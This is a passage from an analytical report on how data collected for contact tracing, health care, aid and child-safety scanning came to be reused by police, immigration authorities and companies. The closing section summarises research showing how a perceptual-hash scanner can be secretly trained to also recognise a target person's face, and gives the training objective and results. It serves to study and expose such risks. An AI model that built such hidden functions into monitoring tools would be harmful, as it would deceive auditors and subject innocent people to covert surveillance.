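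The one known request produced nothing, which supports those who doubted the data's usefulness, but a single case can't settle how useful the data might have been in others. The request also came in the app's second month, when few people had installed it. By 2021, a similar request might well have produced something.

Singh's party voted for the bill anyway, because it left people better protected than the general police power had. Other members wanted the data used more widely and asked the government to add offences such as outrage of modesty (a form of sexual assault) and crimes against vulnerable people. Tan agreed that the data would help solve such cases but refused, because these offences were less serious than those in the seven categories. Members were asking to loosen the first legal limit while Parliament was still debating it, which gives some support to the worry that each further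 use looks only slightly worse than the last.

Enrolment kept rising after the disclosure, despite fears that participation would collapse. In the following month, 350 people asked the government to delete their data and 390,000 joined. By 30 April 2021, about 92% of residents over the age of six had enrolled, and 1,155 people had asked to leave. But enrolment is a poor measure of trust, because some malls and cinemas had made the app or token a condition of entry. People told journalists and politicians that they switched it on at the door and off again inside. Singh asked whether the government could count how many users did this. Without that number, the enrolment figures can't show whether the disclosure made tracing less effective.

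Singapore's TraceTogether programme had been compulsory for migrant workers since May 2020, according to *Singapore’s Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. Users who had tested positive could not have their data deleted from the server, and 47% of migrant workers had tested positive by mid-December. Migrant workers were therefore the most likely to have records in the system, although they had the least choice about joining it.

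### Germany: a ban that officials ignored

Luca, a privately developed German check-in app for bars and restaurants, had official support. In February 2021 the data protection commissioner of Baden-Württemberg said that it met his office's high standard (LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *LfDI Stefan Brink unterstützt die Nutzung der „luca“-App gegen Corona* (2021)).

In November that year a 39-year-old man suffered severe head injuries outside a restaurant in Mainz, in another state, and later died. Investigators asked the local health office for the contact details of people who had been there. The office obtained the details of 21 guests from Luca's operator and passed them to the police, who questioned the guests. *Germany's Covid tracing app data used illegally by police* (Murphy, 2022) reports that the office obtained the data by simulating an infection at the restaurant.

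German law already prohibited prosecutors from using contact data from the Luca app, because the Infection Protection Act allowed such records to be used only for contact tracing. The data protection commissioner for Rhineland-Palatinate opened proceedings. His statement, LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz's *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der LUCA-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft* (2022), records that the authorities involved admitted they had acted unlawfully. He concluded that the prosecutors and the health office had either not known the law or disregarded it, and the prosecutors apologised.

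Luca's developers told Bacchi, in *Pandemic surveillance*, that the app had worked as designed, since police could get the data only by having the health office pretend there was an infection. This is a fair defence of the encryption, but the system relied on the health office to tell the truth about why it wanted the records and had no way to check.

Germany's official tracing app used the Google and Apple system, and nobody could have misused it in this way because it did not track locations, as 9to5Mac pointed out. Both apps ran in the same country during the same epidemic, and the same police force could have turned to either, but only Luca could produce a list of guests, and the police got one from it. The two apps did different jobs, however, so health offices would have lost some of what they wanted from Luca's check-in records if Germany had replaced them with anonymous Bluetooth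 codes.

### Australia: the same protocol under a different law

COVIDSafe, the Australian government's app, used BlueTrace and worked much like TraceTogether, according to *A Survey on Contact Tracing* (2020). Australia's federal parliament banned any use beyond contact tracing in May 2020, within weeks of the launch. No police use of the data is known. The country's intelligence watchdog later reported that agencies had incidentally collected some COVIDSafe data, but it found no evidence that they had decrypted it.

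COVIDSafe was of little use to an investigator because few Australians used it and it identified very few contacts. The ban alone may therefore not explain the difference from Singapore, which had the same protocol, no ban and a police request.

Western Australia's experience slightly strengthens the case for the ban. The state ran its own check-in app, SafeWA, and told residents that only contact tracers would see the data, but no statute guaranteed this. Police used their ordinary powers to obtain SafeWA records, including for an investigation into the murder of a former motorcycle gang leader in December 2020. When police declined to stop, the state government made the matter public and passed a ban in June 2021. Police are not known to have used data from Australia's other system, which had a statutory ban, but they obtained SafeWA data within months despite the state's promise. The check-in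 data was also much more useful to police, so we again can't separate the effect of the law from that of the design.

### Israel and Zhengzhou: other kinds of reuse

Israel, by contrast, used counter-terrorism surveillance for contact tracing. Its internal security service, the Shin Bet, already had access to phone location data, and in March 2020 the government authorised it to use this data to find people who had been near a coronavirus patient. People did not have to install anything to be tracked, and they could not opt out.

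Israel's Supreme Court ruled in April 2020 that the government could not continue using a security monitoring power for contact tracing without primary legislation. Parliament then passed a law, and in March 2021 the court restricted the tracking to patients who did not cooperate with human tracers. The monitoring had served a health purpose, at least for a time, and the government had used it openly enough for opponents to sue. The case suggests that people may object to a feared agency taking over benign work just as much as they object to a benign agency's data passing to a feared one, which is the direction most discussion of repurposing assumes.

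Officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou misused health codes to restrict people's movement. China's health codes gave each person a colour on their phone, and a red code could keep someone off public transport and out of buildings. In June 2022, customers who could not withdraw their savings from several rural banks in Henan province travelled to the city to protest or tried to register there, and their codes turned red although they were not infected. The city's disciplinary authority later found that officials had assigned red codes to 1,317 depositors, and punished five officials.

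A health code system has to let an authority decide who may move about, and the Zhengzhou officials made that decision for a reason other than disease control. Storing less data would not have prevented this. Nobody has that power under the Google and Apple design, which only notifies users that they may have been exposed.

### What the cases have in common

| System | Design | Legal limit at launch | Second use | Consequence |
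|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceTogether, Singapore | Bluetooth; government can decode contacts | None beyond general law; police powers applied | One police request, in a murder case; no useful data | Law limiting police to seven categories of offence |
| Luca, Germany | Venue check-in; data released through health offices | Statutory ban, in force before the police request | Police obtained details of 21 guests | Authorities admitted a breach; regulator opened proceedings |
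| Official app, Germany | Google and Apple; matching on phones | General data protection law | None known | None |
| SafeWA, Western Australia | Venue check-in; state holds records | Promise only | Police obtained records, including in a murder case | Statutory ban in June 2021 |
| COVIDSafe, Australia | Bluetooth; government can decode contacts | Statutory ban within weeks | No police use known | None |
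| Shin Bet tracking, Israel | Phone location data held by a security service | Emergency regulations | Counter-terrorism data used to trace infections | Court required legislation, then restricted use |
| Health code, Zhengzhou | Authority assigns a colour that restricts movement | Epidemic control was the stated purpose | Officials blocked bank depositors | Five officials punished |

Police obtained useful records only from check-in systems, which let the authorities identify everyone at a particular place. Police in Singapore and Western Australia needed no new law or tool. They used general powers that predated the pandemic, and the promises made to users did not limit those powers. They also acted too soon after the systems launched for habituation to explain much.

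Law helped, but less reliably than design. The German ban did not stop the Mainz police, but because of it the authorities had to admit a breach once the facts came out. Singapore's police, by contrast, had acted lawfully throughout, and Parliament later confirmed their access for the most serious crimes. Under a ban, honest officials also know what to refuse, though we don't know how many requests health offices turned down for that reason.

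Most of these seven systems are well known because something went wrong, so the selection problem applies here too. Bacchi briefly mentions another case in Jammu and Kashmir, where the authorities said they had shared data from a tracing app with local police. But Estelle Masse of the digital rights group Access Now told Bacchi that many of the privacy risks feared from Europe's apps "did not materialise". She credited public debate and the decision to keep data on phones.

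Her explanation also shows why the comparison can't isolate the effect of an app's design. A country with strong privacy law and a suspicious public was probably more likely to choose the decentralised system and less likely to give police access to the data. If its app stayed within its purpose, the reason could be the design or the country's law and public opinion, and seven cases are too few to tell which.

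Another argument for decentralised design is that anyone can check in the specification what the server receives. That check doesn't cover what someone could learn from a seized phone, or whether a later software update will collect more data. Google and Apple promised that public health authorities would use the system only for Covid-19, and users had to trust the companies on that.

### What remained after the emergency

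MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024) states that Singapore's government had dismantled the servers behind the TraceTogether app and the SafeEntry check-in system, and had deleted the personal tracing data by 1 February 2024. Techgoondu's *Contact tracing data deleted in Singapore but audit will add transparency* (2024) argues that an audit should confirm the deletion, since outsiders otherwise have only the government's word.

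The government made one exception. Police will keep the TraceTogether data from the May 2020 murder case indefinitely, in case someone challenges the conviction or sentence years later and a court requires disclosure. This is a sensible reason to preserve a case file, but in February 2021 Balakrishnan had told Parliament that data used in such investigations would be deleted once the criminal and court proceedings ended. These are the only records that will outlast the programme. Police obtained them for a purpose users had not been told about, and the government has said they were of no use in the case.

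In March 2024 Singapore's health minister, Ong Ye Kung, asked Parliament to repeal the 2021 limits on police use of contact tracing data, because there was no longer any data to protect. The same bill made permanent many of the government's temporary pandemic powers, such as those to restrict movement and gatherings. Ong (2024), *Speech by Mr Ong Ye Kung, Minister for Health*, lists the checks on those powers: a minister must first declare a public health threat or emergency, each declaration lasts up to 90 days unless extended, and Parliament can annul it. The amendments are now in force, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Amendments to Infectious Diseases Act 1976 in force*.

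Higgs and his critics could both cite this outcome as support for their views. The monitoring system was scaled back as the threat declined, as Posner and Vermeule would expect. The emergency powers remain broader than before, but the government can use them only after a new declaration, and it gave a current reason for keeping them, saying that another pandemic will come.

Elsewhere the tracing apps mostly disappeared. Australia shut down COVIDSafe in August 2022. Britain closed its app, which used the Google and Apple system, in April 2023, and Germany suspended its official one that June. The decentralised apps needed little dismantling, because their servers held no contact records and people stopped uploading keys. Luca's director, Patrick Hennig, instead told Bacchi that the firm's experience with check-ins could streamline restaurant payments and hotel arrivals. The company did move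 into payments, which was also a second use, but one that customers could see and decline.

Singapore has not decided what limits would apply to its next tracing system. Ong argued that the 2021 rules would be obsolete by then, since a future government might collect different data and the public might want different assurances. He said the government would return to Parliament with new legislation "if necessary". Unless Parliament passes new limits before launch, the system will start in the same legal position as TraceTogether did in March 2020, and police will be able to demand its data under section 20 of the Criminal Procedure Code.

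## Case reports from health, crisis and aid data

Most people in Singapore could switch off a contact tracing app, but hospital patients, refugees registering for food and people texting a helpline have much less freedom to withhold information, and they usually reveal more. Some institutions that collected such records have kept an emergency system running for similar work. Others have passed the data to a business or to authorities that the people in the records had reason to fear.

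### The NHS data store

In March 2020 NHS England, which runs the health service in England, set up a COVID-19 data store to show officials where beds, ventilators and staff were running short. The store used software from Palantir, an American data company that also works for armed forces and immigration authorities. Palantir charged £1 for the first few months. Issues in Science and Technology's *A Patriot Act Moment for Science* (2020) cites a Guardian report that the data would contain confidential patient information, including people's conversations with the NHS helpline. A government source told the newspaper that the project showed "insufficient regard for privacy, ethics, or data protection".

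NHS officials wrote in a blog post that they would close the COVID-19 data store once the outbreak was contained. In December 2020 they instead signed a two-year contract with Palantir for about £23 million. The news site openDemocracy sued, and the government agreed to consult the public before extending Palantir's work beyond the pandemic. In November 2023 NHS England awarded a consortium led by Palantir a seven-year contract worth up to £330 million for a permanent successor, the Federated Data Platform. Staff then moved tools they had built during the pandemic onto the new platform.

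The successor does similar work for a wider set of problems. Powell (2026) explains in *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* that a hospital scheduling an operation may have to look in several computer systems to find out what the patient needs and which theatre is free. The platform shows the contents of those systems together, without copying everything into one central database. Each hospital trust controls its own version. Local organisations remove names and NHS numbers from the data they send to NHS England for national planning.

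This continuity is mostly defensible. The health service still holds the data and uses it to treat patients and plan care, and it awarded the long contract through a public tender that MPs and campaigners could dispute. The promise to close the store is harder to defend. NHS England can say that it replaced the store, but a patient who read the blog post in 2020 would hardly have expected a permanent platform from the same supplier.

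Volokh's argument about cost fits this case fairly well. By the time of the tender, NHS staff had used Palantir's software for three years, so choosing it again meant less retraining and rebuilding. NHS England and Palantir maintain that the competition was fair and that the contract guards against dependence on one supplier, but critics dispute both points. The pandemic may have influenced the choice of supplier more than the decision to build a platform, since the health service had struggled with scattered records long before 2020.

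In November 2026 the health minister James Frith told MPs that Palantir's NHS contract would run to 2029 and that a new tender would start in late 2027, according to *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026). Two select committees had recommended ending the contract in March 2027. Hegarty (2026), writing for the campaign group Foxglove in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, complained that ministers had given Palantir two more years when they could have told it to leave. But a new supplier in 2029 would not by itself change which records the platform connects or who may see them, nor would it resolve objections to having a permanent platform.

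### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Crisis Text Line is an American charity whose volunteers counsel people, many of them suicidal, by text message. It keeps the conversations and has used them to work out which new texters are at greatest risk, so that counsellors can answer those texters first. This second use of the data still helps the kind of people who supplied it.

In 2018 the charity Crisis Text Line created Loris, a company that sold software to help customer service staff deal with upset customers. Loris built the software partly on data from the charity's conversations, after the charity had removed names and other identifying details. The charity owned part of Loris and expected a share of its revenue.

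Politico reported the arrangement on 28 January 2022. The charity replied that the data was anonymous, that its terms of service disclosed the sharing, and that Loris was a way to bring more empathy into the world. A member of the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, urged the charity to stop sharing the data. Within three days of the report, the charity had stopped and had asked Loris to delete the data it held. danah boyd, a technology researcher on the charity's board, wrote that she had supported the arrangement but now thought it was wrong.

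The free helpline had a respectable reason to share the data, since it needed money and income from Loris could have paid for more counselling. Nobody is known to have identified a texter from the data. But a friend or relative could recognise a texter from the combination of events in an account of a suicidal crisis, even without a name, so removing identifying details reduces the risk without eliminating it.

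This still counts as harmful repurposing, though the harm is mostly to trust. The texters didn't benefit directly from better customer service, and they bore whatever risk of exposure remained. The charity also stood to lose more than the data was worth to it if even a few people decided not to text.

### The Rohingya refugees' data

In 2017, more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, fled to Bangladesh to escape a campaign of killing and arson by Myanmar's army. From 2018, the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, and the Bangladeshi government jointly registered them, recording family details, photographs and fingerprints. Refugees received a "smart card" they needed to get aid.

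Human Rights Watch reported in June 2021 that Bangladesh had given Myanmar at least 830,000 names, along with biometric and other data, so that Myanmar could assess who was eligible to return. All but one of the 24 refugees it interviewed said nobody had told them the data would be used for anything beyond getting aid. The refugees had each received a receipt with a box ticked to show they agreed to their data going to Myanmar, but the receipt was in English, which only three of them could read.

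UNHCR disputed this account. It said staff had asked refugees separately and expressly whether Bangladesh could share their data with Myanmar, and had told them they would get the card whatever they answered. It also said sharing the data helped establish the refugees' right to go home. That reason is serious, because Myanmar denies most Rohingya citizenship, and a refugee who wants to return may need proof of having lived there.

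The data was not repurposed if UNHCR is right that refugees knew from the start that return was one of the two purposes of collecting it. But if the 23 refugees are right, data that the agency gathered for food and shelter ended up with the government whose army had driven them out. Human Rights Watch's sample of 24 people was not random and is too small to show how often staff explained the choice properly. Even on UNHCR's version, the English receipt is a problem, because it was the refugees' only written record of what they had agreed to. In November 2018, some refugees protested about the registration, partly because they feared that Myanmar would get the data.

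Myanmar had cleared about 42,000 people for return by the time of the report. Of the 24 refugees interviewed, 21 were on its lists, and some had hidden in other camps for fear of being sent back. Bangladesh had not forced anyone on the lists to go. The documented harm was fear, flight to other camps, and the loss of control over their records. Myanmar's army seized full power in February 2021, and neither UNHCR nor Bangladesh can make it give the records back.

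### Medicaid and immigration enforcement

US states run Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, with federal support. Undocumented immigrants can't enrol in federal Medicaid, but Axios' *Trump administration can share certain Medicaid information with ICE, judge rules* (2025) explains how they can still appear in the records. Emergency Medicaid pays hospitals for treating some patients regardless of immigration status, and some states cover people who don't qualify for federal funds.

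The federal Medicaid agency, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), told patients that it used their information only to run its health programmes. Since at least 2013, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that finds and deports people, also had a published policy of not using this data for enforcement. In June 2025 CMS began giving the data to ICE. A formal agreement the next month gave ICE direct access to databases covering more than 78 million people, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*.

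The health department said it had acted within its legal authority, to ensure that Medicaid benefits went only to people lawfully entitled to them. That aim would explain checking who was eligible, but not why ICE mainly wanted current addresses.

#### What the court allowed

Twenty states sued, and two more joined later. In August 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily stopped the sharing of those states' data for immigration enforcement (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2025). He objected that the agencies had dropped a promise that states, doctors and patients relied on, apparently without considering the damage to Medicaid or whether ICE needed more than addresses. He found nothing unlawful in principle about an immigration agency obtaining health data. In a footnote, he doubted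 that CMS could have kept its promise if the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, wanted the data.

The agencies then gave their reasons in writing. ICE withdrew its 2013 policy in October, and CMS announced in the Federal Register (2025) that its earlier assurance had relied on that policy. The new policy took effect on publication, with no public comment period, as KFF, a health policy research organisation, noted in *CMS Plans to Share Data with ICE Could Exacerbate Immigrant Families' Fears* (2025). By Koops's standard this is a borderline case of function creep, because the agencies made the second change openly but did not invite debate.

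On 29 December, Chhabria issued his next ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's second *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). It let CMS share the citizenship, immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number of people who are not lawfully in the country. He relied partly on a statute under which any federal agency's records of foreigners' identity and location "shall be made available" on request. Congress passed that provision in 1952, thirteen years before it created Medicaid. As in Singapore, an older and more general power could override the assurance officials had given.

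ICE argued that reliance on the assurance by people unlawfully in the country deserved "little to no weight", and that the law already required these people to give the government much of this information. The judge called the agencies' documents "hardly masterpieces" but found that they passed the lenient test that applies. He barred everything else, including medical information and data on citizens and lawful permanent residents, because the agencies could not explain what else they wanted or why.

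#### What happened to the limits

The order assumed that CMS could identify which immigrants are unlawfully present. KFF's *Potential Implications of the New Medicaid Data Sharing Agreement* casts doubt on this, because nobody can single out that group if CMS holds data similar to what researchers receive.

Within days of the ruling, CMS sent ICE more data than the ruling allowed. A file it transferred on 7 January 2026 covered millions of people, including some who were in the country legally, and a separate file on refugees in Minnesota included US citizens. In March the states asked the court to enforce its order and sought to find out what CMS had shared and how immigration officials and their contractors had used it (Plaintiff States, *Plaintiffs' Motion to Enforce the Third Preliminary Injunction Order*, 2026). According to Adlin's *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction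 Fight* (2026), the government agreed at a hearing on 30 April to stop using the data until the judge clarified the limits. In late May Chhabria ordered a temporary halt to the sharing.

Joffe-Block (2026), in *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*, reported in July that ICE had passed the January file to Palantir, which runs an app that shows ICE agents the addresses of people they may deport. CMS had also accidentally sent ICE the same file again while trying to share data from states outside the lawsuit. ICE said it deleted that copy without using it. A wider search the next day found that half a dozen ICE users still had the January version. An ICE official, Alberto Briseno, told the court that the agency could not be sure it had found every variation of the file. Asked about Palantir's copy, the government said that staff had shared the file in a Microsoft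 Teams chat and that it was no longer there. That does not rule out that someone had downloaded it.

On 3 September Chhabria ruled that ICE may not have data on people with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. He was sceptical about giving it data on two other groups in the country lawfully but temporarily: people protected because they arrived as children, and people from countries the government has judged unsafe for return. Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* reported that he told the states and the government to agree on the scope of the injunction.

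The case for sharing is that Congress wrote the immigration laws and the law on access to records, and an agency enforcing them needs to know where people live. A voter who supports deportation may see no reason for one part of the government to hide an address from another. But hospitals obtained many of these addresses from people who needed emergency treatment, and the assurance was meant to stop them from staying away. Breaking it helps enforcement agencies, but most of the harm falls on hospitals and patients. The transfer of data on citizens and lawful residents was more clearly harmful repurposing, even by the government's own reasoning, because it served no purpose that the government was prepared to defend.

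Other services face similar demands. Scripps News' *Judge orders Mamdani to comply with ICE records request in NYC* (2026) reported that in November 2026 a federal judge ordered New York City to comply with a subpoena for information about residents of a Bronx homeless shelter. A subpoena for one shelter is narrower than access to a national database, and the city could contest it before handing anything over.

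### Consent from people who need help

Each of these institutions could claim some form of agreement, but they asked for it in very different ways. Crisis Text Line sent texters a link to terms of service about 50 paragraphs long. Someone in a suicidal crisis is unlikely to read them, and anyone who does must accept them or lose the counsellor. UNHCR says it asked a separate question and promised the card whatever the answer. CMS did not ask patients to agree to enforcement use, and had told them their data would not be used that way.

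The EU's GDPR requires consent to be "freely given", and its preamble warns against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power, especially if a public authority is asking. The International Committee of the Red Cross's data protection handbook advises aid workers that consent is often an unsuitable basis for handling the data of people who depend on aid. An aid agency can still register a hungry family in order to feed them, but it needs a different justification to use their data for anything else.

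UNHCR's stated procedure is much better than a link to long terms and conditions, because it separates receiving aid from agreeing to share data. But it works only if refugees understand the question and believe that refusing carries no penalty. A refugee who has just given fingerprints to an official, and who needs the card to get food, may reasonably doubt that. Ticking "yes" is then weak evidence that the person wants Myanmar to have the data.

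Consent should still matter, however, because some refugees do want to go home and some former texters might gladly let researchers study their conversations. Ignoring their wishes would treat them as unable to decide for themselves. UNHCR could instead ask for consent after a family has its card, in a language the family speaks, and Crisis Text Line could ask a week after the conversation. Fewer people would probably agree, which suggests that some agreed earlier because they needed help.

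Even well-timed consent does little to protect patients from immigration enforcement. Few people would agree to let a hospital give their address to an agency that wants to deport them, so a government that wants those addresses will rely on compulsion. Patients therefore need a legal limit that does not depend on their agreement. The Medicaid assurance did not provide one because it was only a policy.

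### Evidence that people stayed away

The strongest practical argument against these transfers is that people will avoid services they need. In the Medicaid case, senior officials from California, Washington, Maryland and Delaware, along with representatives of healthcare providers, gave the court written declarations. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, they described widespread fear, people leaving Medicaid, and less use of emergency and preventive care. These witnesses know their programmes well, but they were supporting one side of a lawsuit, and their declarations do not establish how many people went without treatment.

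KFF cites its 2025 survey with the New York Times, in which 51% of immigrant adults said they worried about health information reaching immigration authorities. The survey came before CMS published its new policy, so it can't measure that policy's effect. It also measured worry rather than use of care, and a worried parent may still take a sick child to hospital. Immigration arrests were rising at the same time, which could frighten people away from clinics even if no agency had shared health data.

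Enrolment figures would not settle the question either, because California stopped enrolling undocumented adults in full state coverage in January 2026, and numbers there would have fallen anyway. A better test would compare emergency visits by immigrants with those by similar citizens, before and after the news of June 2025, in states with different exposure to the policy.

Judges have disagreed about how much such evidence proves. Chhabria found that the declarations showed likely irreparable harm to the states. In September 2026 a New York judge refused to block the health department's broader plan to share aid recipients' information with other agencies, including Homeland Security. The nonprofits that sued had not shown that recipients faced irreparable harm, according to Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*.

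In England, the government planned in 2021 to collect patients' records from family doctors for research and planning, and more than a million people opted out of data sharing in a single month. Their records became unavailable for some medical research, though they had not stopped seeing their doctors. Officials can count this effect of distrust, but a helpline cannot count the people who decide not to text, because they leave no record of the decision.

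## Child safety scanning: court rulings and laboratory tests

Scanning for child abuse images examines pictures that people store or send for their own reasons, whereas patients and refugees gave their details to an institution. Nearly all of the people whose pictures are scanned have done nothing wrong. This scanning is easier to support than most monitoring, because each new copy of an abuse image harms the child in it again. But an operator can make the software search for other material just by changing the list it checks against.

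### How image matching works

Child protection organisations keep collections of pictures that their analysts have confirmed as illegal. Companies generally can't hold those pictures, because possessing them is a crime, so they work from a list of perceptual hashes. A perceptual hash is a short code that stays nearly the same when someone crops, resizes or recompresses the picture. Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, describe how a scanner uses the list:

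1. The scanner computes the hash of each picture a user uploads or sends.
2. It measures the distance between that hash and those on the list, for instance by counting the digits that differ.
3. If any distance falls below a set threshold, it flags the picture as a probable copy.
4. A person looks at the flagged picture before anyone acts on it.

A looser threshold catches more altered copies but flags more innocent pictures. Jain and colleagues tested ordinary matching models on edited images. The models caught half of the copies at a threshold where about 90% of the flags were correct, and a third at a stricter threshold where 99% were correct.

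None of the first three steps depends on what a picture shows. The hash of an abuse image and the hash of a protest poster are both strings of digits, and the software compares them in the same way. Only the people who compile the list limit the search to child abuse. Outsiders can't check their work by looking at the pictures, because the law that protects the victims forbids it. The reviewer at the last step may still catch a wrong entry, if they are independent of whoever added it.

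### Piracy and terrorist content

In 2004 BT introduced Cleanfeed, a filter that blocks web pages on a list from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and reports abuse images. Cleanfeed compares web addresses, not hashes, but it too blocks whatever is on its list. The Newzbin2 case extended its use to copyright. Film studios had won a judgment against Newzbin, a site that helped members find pirated films, but the site reappeared offshore under a new name. In July 2011 Mr Justice Arnold ordered BT to block it. *NewzBin2* (Meale, 2011) describes this as the first such order against an internet provider.

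BT argued that the order would amount to general monitoring of its customers and would infringe freedom of expression. The judge rejected both arguments, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. BT had advertised its ability to prevent other abuse of its service, so it could not deny having that ability, according to the case note *Twentieth Century Fox Film Corp and Others v British Telecommunications Plc*. On cost, the judge observed that BT would merely be using a technical solution it already employed for a different purpose. BT accepted that this was feasible and did not suggest that it would cost too much. It later estimated about £5,000 to set up the block and £100 for each update, and the judge made BT pay because it profited from the service people were using to infringe copyright. The final order, reproduced in SCL's *Newzbin Block* (2011), covered customers whose connections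 already ran through Cleanfeed.

This is unusually direct evidence for the cost-lowering slope, because the judge cited the existing filter as a reason for the order. It doesn't prove that the studios would have lost without Cleanfeed, since British law had allowed such orders since 2003. Courts went on to block more than 500 websites, according to a commentary excerpted in vLex's *Twentieth Century Fox Film Corpn v Newzbin Ltd*. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court ruled in a trade mark case that the rights holder should pay the provider's costs of complying, so later applicants had to consider whether a block was worth the money. By Koops's standard, none of this was function creep, because BT could contest the new use in open court before it began.

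Technology companies extended hash matching to terrorist content by agreement among themselves. In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of hashes of terrorist images and videos that they had removed. An industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, now runs it, and each member decides what to do about a match. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch in March 2019, Facebook said it had removed 1.5 million copies of the video in 24 hours, more than 1.2 million of them at upload. The database at first mostly covered groups on a United Nations sanctions list, but in 2021 the forum decided to add attackers' manifestos and other documents.

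Few people would want those 1.2 million uploads restored. But terrorist material is harder to define than abuse images, which hardly anyone may lawfully hold. A journalist or war crimes investigator can have a good reason to post part of an execution video, and a matching hash shows only that the footage is the same, not why someone posted it.

### Apple's plan to scan on the phone

Most companies scan pictures on their own servers, which requires them to be able to read what users store there. In August 2021 Apple proposed client-side scanning, which checks files on the user's own device before they are encrypted or sent. It would have covered only photographs on their way to iCloud Photos, Apple's online storage. Apple (2021) set out the design in a review of the ways someone might abuse it:

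1. At least two child safety organisations, under different governments, supply hashes of known abuse images. Apple keeps only the hashes that appear on lists from more than one jurisdiction.
2. Apple encrypts that list and ships it inside the operating system, identical for every user in the world.
3. The phone computes a hash of each photograph bound for iCloud and attaches a "safety voucher", which contains the encrypted result of the comparison and a small copy of the picture. The phone itself can't tell whether there was a match.
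4. Apple's servers can open vouchers only when an account exceeds a set number of matches, initially 30, and then only the vouchers that match.
5. Apple's staff look at the small copies. If they confirm abuse material, they disable the account and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports.

The hashing method, NeuralHash, runs a picture through a neural network to produce a long series of numbers. It then takes a set of measurements on those numbers and reduces each to a 0 or a 1, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *How Apple intends checking images for CSAM* (2021). The fourth step uses a form of private set intersection, a method for finding the items two lists share without revealing the rest. Apple's variant reveals the shared items only once their number passes the threshold, according to Decentralized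 Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021). In effect, each match supplies one piece of a key, and the key works only with enough pieces. Phones would also send some dummy vouchers so that Apple couldn't count the matches in an account below the threshold.

Apple tested NeuralHash on 100 million photographs that were not abuse images and found three false matches. In setting the threshold of 30 matches, it cautiously assumed a higher rate of one false match per million photographs. At that rate, someone with five million photographs would have five false matches on average. If errors were independent, the chance of reaching 30 would be about three in a hundred trillion, well below Apple's limit of one wrongly flagged account in a trillion. Errors may not be independent, because people take many nearly identical pictures, so the human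 check still mattered.

#### Could a government add other pictures?

Digital rights groups and security researchers feared that governments would turn the system into mass surveillance, as MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) reported. Apple accepted that somebody might put other images on the list, by mistake or under coercion. Its main safeguard was the two-jurisdiction rule, which would stop a government from adding images alone. Since everyone received the same list, Apple could not send a different one to a suspect, and auditors could check the list against a published code. If an ordinary photograph matched anyway, Apple's reviewers would see it and not report it. In a separate set of answers that month, Apple said it would refuse any government's demand to add other images.

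*Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin et al., 2021) argued that Apple's limits were mostly matters of policy, which Apple could change or a legislature could override. Troncoso, whose team had designed the decentralised contact tracing system, was one of the fourteen security researchers who wrote it. A company without a scanner can truthfully tell a government that it is unable to search people's phones, but once it has one, the government need only ask it to lengthen the list of material the scanner looks for. The researchers also pointed out that a scanner on a server reaches only what users have given the provider, whereas one on a phone could in time reach everything on it. They expected offenders to alter pictures to escape detection, and pranksters or enemies to craft harmless-looking pictures that the scanner would flag.

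Apple's two-jurisdiction rule is a real obstacle, though a weaker one against governments that cooperate closely. The researchers could cite no case of a government widening such a system, because nobody had deployed one. Ludvigsen, Nagaraja and Daly went further in *YASM (Yet Another Surveillance Mechanism)* (2022). They wrote that there was "no doubt" states would use similar scanning in other situations, such as catching dissidents or protesters, though this was a prediction. They also offered a proof that client-side scanning can't achieve its purpose, because an offender who is caught once will move to another service. This shows only that scanning will miss some offenders, as all policing does.

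#### Why Apple withdrew

Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. It gave fuller reasons in August 2023 in a letter to the Heat Initiative, a child safety group that was pressing the company to reconsider. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, wrote that scanning everyone's stored photographs would create new openings for data thieves. He added that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance", the same objection Apple had defended its safeguards against two years earlier.

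The British government later reportedly ordered Apple to provide a way into encrypted data, though not through a scanner. Apple then stopped offering its strongest iCloud encryption to new users in Britain in February 2025. It said it would never build a back door, but people in Britain lost a protection that users elsewhere kept. A company may therefore keep its promise to refuse a demand and still leave its customers less protected.

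### A scanner with a hidden second function

Auditors can rely on checking a list of hashes only if the matching software does nothing except find copies. Jain and colleagues tested whether the software's supplier could secretly train it to also recognise a particular person's face.

They first trained ten ordinary models on a million images to give copies of the same picture similar hashes. They then trained ten more models on both this task and a second one, recognising a target person. Each model had a different target and was trained on 100 photographs of that person and many of other people. The training favoured similar hashes for all pictures of the target but treated every picture of anyone else as a separate image, so each model learned to recognise one face but not faces in general. Training minimised (1 − *w*) × copy error + *w* × face error, where the weight *w* set the balance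 between the two tasks.

| Median result | Ordinary models | Models with hidden function |
|---|---|---|
| Score for finding copies, out of 100 | 59.4 | 59.2 |
| New photographs of the target flagged | 1.2% | 67.2% |
| Photographs of other people wrongly matched to the target, per million | 5.7 | 82.7 |
| New photographs of a non-target matched to that person's earlier ones | 1.1% | 0.5% |

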